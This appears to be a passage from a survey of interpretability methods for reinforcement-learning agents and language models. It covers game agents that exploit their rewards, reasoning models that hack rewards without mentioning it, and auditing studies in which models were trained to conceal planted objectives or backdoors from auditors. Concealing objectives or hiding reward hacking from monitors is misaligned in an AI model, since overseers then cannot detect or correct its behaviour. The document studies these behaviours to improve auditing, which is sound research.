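p_agent(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce τ, averaged over many possible rewards, and p_device(τ) is the probability that a policy without a goal would produce it. An agent that avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place meets the definition, while one that stumbles into lava has only shown a lack of skill.

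### Heatmaps of agents playing Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine the network that played Atari Pinball. After extensive training, the heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels that represent high-scoring switches, and the flippers received no relevance at any point in the game. When the researchers looked at the games that produced these heatmaps, they found that the network was nudging the table. It moved the ball over a switch four times, which activated a score multiplier, and then scored endlessly. The Atari program tolerates this much nudging, but a real table would tilt after a few strong movements.

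The heatmaps helped the researchers decide what to look for, but the games themselves are the stronger evidence, because anyone can see that the network scores without the flippers. The network had learned very well how to earn the reward, so if its designers wanted a player that could cope with a real table, they chose the wrong reward.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An efficient strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall at one side, so that the ball destroys the top bricks from behind. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed six training runs and measured, for the ball, the paddle and the tunnel,

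relative relevance = (mean relevance of the object's pixels) / (mean relevance of all pixels)

At first, relevance lay mainly on the ball. The paddle became more important as the network learned to hit the ball, and relevance later moved to the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as the network developing a strategy that human players also use.

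### Testing a heatmap by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, doubted that such heatmaps justify claims about strategy. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used heatmaps of agents as evidence. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

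To test three claims themselves, they used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. The program then drew a normal picture of the altered game, without the blurred or missing patches that some heatmap methods introduce. Their agents and heatmap methods differed from those of Lapuschkin and colleagues, so their results do not directly contradict the Breakout findings.

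Their heatmaps for Breakout also highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims at it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But the highlight on the tunnel weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. It also did not move with the tunnel when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels, but only where they usually opened during training.

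In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the heatmaps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to 0 at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, typically because it died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlight was at most 0.274.

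The heatmaps correctly showed that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, even though the score should not affect which way to turn. Atrey and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the agent had learned which action to take at each score, which would work because Amidar is deterministic. But the heatmaps did not show which changes to the score would harm the agent's play most.

The third claim, that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies, came from watching heatmaps in which those enemies seemed to stand out. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and how strongly the heatmap highlighted it were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. Measuring this over many frames would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim, without moving the enemies.

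### What a CoinRun agent detects, and what it pursues

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used an intervention to support their explanation of a CoinRun agent. CoinRun generates every level at random, and the agent must avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach the coin at the end. The agent's network outputs a policy and a value, which estimates the chance of completing the level.

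Hilton and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and grouped the results into a few features. These features responded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins generally raised the value, and enemies lowered it. The features also helped explain mistakes. At one point the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

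To check their interpretation, they edited the network so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature, much as the projection in ClArC removes an artefact. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure. The table shows the percentage of levels failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
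| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused the failures expected from the feature's name, so the names were largely right. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased, perhaps because enemies can change direction. However, the buzzsaw edit caused far fewer failures than making buzzsaws invisible did, so the explanation must have left out other ways the network detects them.

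The method also seemed to depend on training on many different levels. Two researchers rated 4% to 53% of the features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues call these ratings subjective and noisy, and consider the link between variety and interpretability unproven.

Varied layouts still left some ambiguity. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of each level, so the network can use either to recognise that the end is near. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules give the same value in ordinary levels, but they differ if someone moves the coin.

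Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game. Agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The success rate alone could have hidden this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

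An agent can ignore coins even though another agent for nearly the same game has a clear coin feature. That feature was identified mainly through its effect on the value estimate, and Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal. An explanation of the value estimate can therefore be accurate without showing what the agent is trying to achieve.

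Changing the training levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

The designers' intended goal is sometimes unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow object", and the training did not distinguish the two. An explanation could have revealed the dependence on colour before the test.

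An agent's learned values may not reveal what outcome an action is meant to bring about either. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove this with a small example. If two routes each lead to a reward of 2, the value of the starting point is 2 whichever route the agent has learned to take. They therefore record extra information during training. Their "belief map" H(s, a) estimates how often the agent will visit each later state-action pair after taking action a in state s, with distant visits counting less. If R lists the reward for each pair, then

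Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a) · R

where Q is the learned value and the sum runs over all pairs. In blackjack, the map of a poorly trained agent overestimated how often another card would take the hand over 21, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. The equation is guaranteed to hold when the values are stored in a table, but not when neural networks estimate them.

### Explaining the reward function itself

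Few real tasks have a built-in score, as games do, so developers often train a reward model on human preferences or demonstrations. They could test the reward model by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. But Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that this is expensive, and that poor behaviour could come from either the reward or the agent's training.

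In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied explanation methods to learned rewards. They describe a car whose indicator light turns on whenever the driver brakes. A system that learns from this driver might reward braking only when the light is on. They also argue that goals may be easier to understand than the behaviour that achieves them. For example, a visitor who cannot predict which turns a local driver will take can still predict that the car will reach the airport.

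Michaud and colleagues first used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 if the agent covered a goal block that had been visible a step earlier, and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from the pictures before and after each step. Gradients showed that the network mostly used the picture after the step, so it could not be following the true rule, which depends on both pictures. The researchers suspected that it predicted 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because the agent hides the block by covering it.

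They tested this with pictures made by hand:

- without any goal block, the network's output was close to 1 instead of 0;
- with two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it was close to 0 instead of 1;
- with many goal blocks, it was strongly negative.

The suspicion was correct, but the fault had little effect on the agent. In a version of the game with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward there was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. The fault would be serious if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the learned reward would favour going to that object.

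A similar problem arose in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended most on the score display. The display changes as soon as the player scores, so the network only had to detect that change. In Breakout the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier but left the Breakout reward unchanged, as expected from the heatmaps. Even so, an agent trained on the noisy reward performed somewhat comparably to one trained on the original. An explanation can therefore show that a reward depends on the wrong thing without showing that an agent trained on it will behave badly.

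### Simplifying a reward and comparing routes

Very different rewards can encourage the same behaviour, which makes an unfamiliar reward hard to judge. Jenner and Gleave therefore look for a simpler reward that is equivalent to the learned one. They use potential shaping, which changes a reward r to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, Φ gives each state a number, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count less. Over an episode, all the Φ terms cancel except the one for the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

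In a corridor with squares A and B and a goal, an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. If Φ is −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal, and γ is 1 for simplicity, the shaped reward is 1 for moving from A to B, −1 for moving back, and 2 for moving from B to the goal. A direct walk from A and a walk that goes back to A once both earn 3, just as both earned 1 before shaping, even though the shaped reward appears to favour every step in the right direction. Shaping again with the signs of Φ reversed would restore the original reward.

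Jenner and Gleave's program searches for a suitable Φ automatically. One version minimises the average size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are mostly zero, and another minimises the change from one step to the next. When the researchers deliberately complicated simple rewards by shaping, the program recovered something close to the originals. In the grid experiments, rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences remained noisy and hard to read. Shaping could not remove this noise, so the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, but the method doesn't measure how serious they are.

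*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward by comparing short pieces of behaviour. Each explanation gives part of an agent's actual route, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward for each. For example, if driving straight earns 4 and swerving earns 2, a user may suspect that the reward penalises swerving.

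The method looks for pairs that differ greatly in reward, follow similar routes and start at a point where the choice of action matters. It also favours alternatives that are short, realistic and unlike those already shown. Its best search algorithm builds alternatives one action at a time. Before each action, it tries random continuations, scores the resulting pairs on all six criteria and chooses the action with the best results.

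Wehner and colleagues tested whether explanations help a user predict an agent's reward in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network replaced the human user. It received 46 hand-made features of each route, such as the time spent using an item, and learned from 800 explanations to predict the reward of new routes. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variance. Explanations from a search algorithm were more informative than random ones.

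No people took part, and the experiment covered one learned reward in one environment. A person could hardly study 800 pairs, but might learn more from a single pair than the network did. Still, the result shows that the explanations contain some general information about the reward, though far from all of it.

### Breaking a reward into stated objectives

The reward model for a chatbot scores free text. It might give higher scores to clear answers, long answers or flattery, and its developers may not have thought of everything that raises the score. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that describes such a reward as a short list of objectives in plain language. It needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the chatbot saved during training.

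An objective is a description such as "increase response length", together with a score from 0 to 1 for every answer, which another language model assigns. Obj-Disco looks for at most k objectives r₁ to r_k whose scores, combined by a simple function C, come close to the true reward R. Its error for an answer y to a prompt x is

(R(x, y) − C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)))²

Starting from an empty list, it repeats these steps:

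1. **Find what the list does not explain.** Draw a random pool of prompts, average the error for each prompt over the checkpoints, and keep the prompts with the largest errors.
2. **Propose objectives.** Show a language model the answers that successive checkpoints gave to these prompts, along with the objectives already found, and ask it to describe the main trend.
3. **Choose one.** Fit C again with each proposed objective added. Keep the proposal that gives the smallest error, fitting C on early checkpoints and measuring the error on later ones.
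4. **Check the wording.** Ask several language models to score answers from the description alone. Their average must be close to the objective's own scores.
5. **Check the trend.** The average score must follow a simple curve over training, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off.
6. **Add or reject.** Add the objective if it passes both checks, and otherwise continue without it. Stop when the list contains k objectives.

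Suppose the true reward is 0.7·clarity + 0.3·length, and the list so far contains only clarity. Two equally clear answers, one short and one long, earn 0.7 and 1. A rule based on clarity alone gives both the same score. The best single score is 0.85, which is off by 0.15 for each answer. Prompts with errors like this are therefore sent to the proposing model, which may detect that answers are getting longer. Adding length to the list reduces the error to zero.

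Obj-Disco also selects a few prompts, along with answers from successive checkpoints, to help people understand an objective. It chooses examples that follow the overall trend closely and cover different topics.

Chen and colleagues tested the list by training a new chatbot on it and calculating

Model-Fit = (average true reward of the chatbot trained on the list) / (average true reward of the chatbot trained on the true reward)

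The experiments used two language models, two training algorithms and four datasets. Some rewards combined three known objectives, while others came from reward models that developers use in practice. Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently exceeded 90%. A simpler method, which prompted a language model for the whole list at once, sometimes came close but varied more.

This figure does not mean that the list contains 90% of the objectives. The formula also doesn't subtract the chatbot's average reward before training. If training with the true reward raises the average from 0.8 to 1, and training with the list raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, Model-Fit is 90%, although the list produced only half the improvement.

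Two experiments with people gave more modest results. In the first, participants saw an answer from the original chatbot and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from the Obj-Disco chatbot 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the simpler method and 20.6% for the untrained model. In the second, participants tried to identify the right objective among four from the selected examples. They succeeded 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% with random examples, which is about the same as guessing.

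The most relevant test for an auditor used a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. Obj-Disco found that the model favoured specific advice and long answers, and that it also gave a small weight to the objective "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, and the simpler method never did. If the runs are independent, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of two runs would find such an objective. Scoring the chatbot on 15 objectives written in advance by people found an undesirable one in 44.1% of runs. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between 44.1% and 58.8%, but a prepared list can't reveal an objective that nobody thought to include.

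A language model judged here whether an objective was undesirable, whereas researchers who plant an objective for an audit know what counts as finding it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may be biased and that the method needs a lot of computation. The trend check could also reject a real objective if the behaviour first increases and then declines. Even a correct list of objectives describes the reward, so developers still have to test whether the chatbot has learned these objectives or something correlated with them.

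### Do reasoning models mention that they exploit a reward?

A language model that exploits a faulty reward might reveal this in its chain of thought. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests could write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. The 2025 study that gave hints to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by a different Chen and colleagues, also looked at this. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), it found that the models did not mention reward hacking in their reasoning, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor, which could have taught them to hide it. Training that rewarded only correct outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped. The study concluded that reading the reasoning can reveal undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out.

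The later survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal their plan in their reasoning when a hack requires many steps and a lot of exploration. When the hack is direct, they frequently carry it out without mentioning it. One possible explanation is that a model has to work out a complicated hack in writing but can carry out a simple one without written steps. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then be more useful for elaborate hacks than for simple ones, which may also be the most common.

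Newer reasoning models seem to explain themselves more faithfully than models that answer directly, but the evidence is limited. Young describes a comparison that found a substantial advantage for three reasoning models, but it tested only one kind of hint, a remark about the user's opinion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can make models use shortcuts more often without disclosing them proportionately more often. For example, if shortcuts rise from 10% to 40% of all answers and disclosed shortcuts rise from 5% to 10%, undisclosed shortcuts rise from 5% to 30%.

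Young also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a problem from the reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out an important factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a developer can't assume that results for one model apply to another. The survey of reasoning models suggests that a model's internal activity may be a more reliable signal than its written reasoning. Auditors of current models search that activity for signs of reasoning about grading.

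## Can auditors find an objective that was deliberately planted in a language model?

An auditor who searches a current model's activations doesn't know what there is to find, so if the auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the method may have missed a fault. Researchers therefore plant behaviours in language models, much as they planted watermarks in training pictures, and have auditors look for them without being told what they are. The researchers can then count how often a method finds the planted behaviour. Obj-Disco's search for undesirable objectives had no known right answer to check against.

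In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published a well-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Teams of people who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) lists behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders as the evidence that such audits draw on.

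The game showed that people can find a concealed objective, but it had too few teams (four) and models (one) to show how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded. Even if every team had the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with a chance anywhere from 19% to 99%. The same people can't play again once they know the answer.

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the test repeatable by giving the same model to agents (language models that plan an investigation and use tools on their own). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents did better on a benchmark of this type with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. But repeated tests on one planted objective provide little evidence about whether agents can find others.

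### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are visible in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another responds to impossible programming problems with code that merely recognises the tests.

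Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The researchers planted each behaviour with either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had displayed it. They borrowed this second method from the 2025 game.

Many of the resulting models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these admissions and rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write, and these models became more secretive.

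The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any was right. The researchers repeated this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. Prefilling makes the model continue an answer that the agent has begun. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, without conversation formatting. In the assisted versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the technique, and the agent receives all the results at once.

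| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0 |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0 |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated search for misbehaviour | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Five tools use the model's internals. One steers the model towards honesty by adding to its activations a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers. Another uses steering derived from prompts that tend to produce admissions. The other three are sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would predict; and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words.

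These internal tools helped with one of the four types of model. Among models trained without KTO, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but success stayed at about 34% for those trained on conversations. With KTO, agents did worse with the internal tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. The gains and losses roughly cancel out over the whole benchmark. Honesty steering accounts for much of the lack of overall improvement. The published averages imply that the other four tools reached between 38% and 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

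Sparse autoencoders occasionally helped. One model opposes AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with assisted prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools. All 12 were trained without KTO, which could help explain why the internal tools did better on the half of the benchmark without KTO.

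How a model was trained mattered at least as much as which tool was used. Average success was 51.3% for models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the second group. Assisted text completion, the best tool overall, found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because those models had learned to produce text about it. None of the models had learned to evade tools that read activations, and a model that had might be even harder to audit.

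### Good evidence that an agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools provided relevant evidence without making the agent more successful, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion. When it could prefill the model's answer, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

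A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Agents with the summaries found the model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering caused a different problem. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

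An agent may read the evidence and still not form the right suspicion. For the model that writes code to recognise tests, the autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem. Human auditors can make the same mistake, because even when a feature shows what a model is processing, they must still work out what the model might be doing wrong with it.

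Better auditors could narrow the gap. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. Their first rewards had the same fault as the pinball player's, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. The trained auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its skill carried over to the AuditBench models.

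Rosu and Wang had to include models without a planted behaviour in the training to keep false alarms rare. AuditBench has no such models, so its success rates don't show how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Its agent may also make ten guesses, so an auditor that always listed the ten most common faults of chatbots would have some success but be useless in practice.

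### Models that will not explain themselves

An agent with a sparse autoencoder may find a behaviour it could also have found by asking the model. To measure what internal methods add, researchers need to control how much a model reveals about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Each copy learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Every case lists ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how high the risk is. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of these facts. The copies differ in what they learned to say about their answers:

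- some give the true reason, for example that logging is off;
- some learned only to answer yes or no;
- some confidently cite facts that play no part in the rule.

The auditor sees a model's answers to 10 random cases, plus the output of at most one tool for the same cases. GPT-5.1 then guesses the rule, and GPT-4.1 uses this guess to predict the model's answers to 90 other cases. The score is the share of these answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

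Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's answer to a new case X, D is the set of known answers, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X do. If W reveals nothing new, the gain is zero. If it reveals 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This limit applies to an ideal auditor, who makes perfect use of the available information. A real auditor can gain more if the tool makes up for the auditor's poor reasoning.

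The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly. Relevance patching (RelP) belongs to the same family as the gradient and gives each fact a relevance score. Circuit tracing maps how internal features lead to the output.

| Added to the 10 known answers | True explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
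| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Reading the explanations worked better than any internal method when they were true, but lowered accuracy slightly when they were misleading. The two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points on average compared with using the known answers alone, and the other internal methods made no reliable difference.

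Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the 10 known answers. It used neither a language model nor the activations, yet it scored 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5%, about the same as the gradient. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Still, its result means that making better use of the known answers could help as much as using the gradient did. Among the internal methods, only RelP did clearly better than the program, and it did not do so when the explanations were misleading.

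RelP was more useful for identifying which facts the rule used. For models without explanations, it raised the F1 score on this task from 61.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose much less because an auditor who knows that risk matters still has to find out whether the threshold is 50 or 70. RelP also helped more when fewer answers were known, and with 3 known answers instead of 10, its lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models with no or misleading explanations.

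To find out why the other methods failed, Zhong and colleagues calculated an importance score for each fact and examined what determined it. With RelP, whether the fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variance in scores. With the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens might therefore give a car's colour a high score in every model, whether or not colour affected the decision. This resembles the problem with the heatmaps that highlighted a watermark regardless of what the network had learned.

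A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor, but the best of the 78 variants it tested gained only 1 to 2 points on RelP. Zhong and colleagues find this worrying because short rules with labelled facts should be easier to recover than a real model's objectives. However, their auditor could not choose which cases to ask about, though a real auditor normally can.

### Looking for what is new in a model

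The tools in AuditBench and Pando examine one model at a time. An auditor could instead compare the model with others and focus on the differences. This would also save work, because each model's sparse autoencoder has thousands of features that someone normally has to interpret from scratch.

Wu and Che train a single autoencoder on several models at once. They call the result a reference feature atlas. For a text that k models have processed, with activations h₁ to h_k, it computes one shared list of features z, from which a separate decoder Dᵢ rebuilds each model's activations:

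z = E(h₁, …, h_k), ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

Analysts interpret these features once. When a new model arrives, the auditor fits only a new decoder D for it and calculates what the shared features leave unexplained:

r = h − Dz

Suppose the new model's activations are (3, 2, 4) and the shared features account for (3, 2, 1). The remainder r is then (0, 0, 3). A second, smaller autoencoder splits such remainders into features, which should represent whatever the reference models lack.

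Wu and Che tested this by planting three objectives in each of two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each time, the atlas came from four other models. They then ranked the features of the remainder by how much more active they were in texts that showed the objective than in ordinary texts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th with an ordinary autoencoder and 9th with an autoencoder trained on a pair of models.

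However, the ranking relies on texts that already show the objective. The models promoted their objective in response to every prompt designed to bring it out, so anyone who read the answers would have noticed it. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known behaviour inside a model, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

Wu and Che also suppressed the six most distinctive directions while the models were writing, and the planted objectives disappeared from all the answers. But suppression could also make answers generic, and a generic answer wouldn't mention a dessert brand. The comparison prompts can't rule this out because they were again scored on whether the planted objective appeared, and it had never appeared in those answers even before suppression.

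The method can't find a fault that all the reference models share. If they all flatter users, the atlas will already include flattery and the method won't flag it. The method can also flag harmless differences. In the original Qwen model, Wu and Che found unexplained features about emergency powers and the suspension of media during unrest. Suppressing them changed how the model wrote about politics. Nobody had planted these features, so there is no right answer to check the findings against, and Wu and Che acknowledge that a different set of reference models might have accounted for them.

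A developer who has fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) can compare it with its earlier version. In November 2026, two linked articles proposed doing this neuron by neuron, without training an autoencoder. A neuron in the relevant layers adds a(x)·w to the model's activations, where a(x) is how strongly the neuron responds to the input x and w is a fixed vector. Most researchers had turned away from single neurons because the same neuron responds to inputs that are unrelated to each other.

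Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a neuron is easier to understand by what it adds than by what it responds to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

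Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then compared fine-tuned models with their originals. Some of the fine-tuned models had planted backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger sets off. Training on narrow data had made others broadly misaligned or given them a preference. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It also suggested that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had. If that holds generally, descriptions of the original model's neurons would still be useful after fine-tuning.

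### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Comparing a model with its original may work unusually well when someone has just planted a behaviour in it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a love of cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

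δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

δ was related to the planted behaviour even though the texts were not. When the researchers converted δ into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. They also added a multiple of δ to a model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. The cat-loving model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, but when it was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with δ added, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

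An agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents were worse at identifying details. The first got a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted. If all the training documents are about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about baking. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the same component from the original model. The models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well. Two of the three models tested also predicted unrelated texts better, as expected if δ had been a harmful bias. The third did not, possibly because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement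 disrupted it.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was unrelated, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. An objective that a model picks up during such training could therefore be much harder to find.

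These findings mainly concern methods that compare a model with its original or with other models, such as the neuron comparison and the atlas. They apply less directly to AuditBench, which included no tool that compares a model with its original. But the findings may help explain why AuditBench's models trained on documents were easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning could make their models easier to audit than models that acquired their faults naturally.

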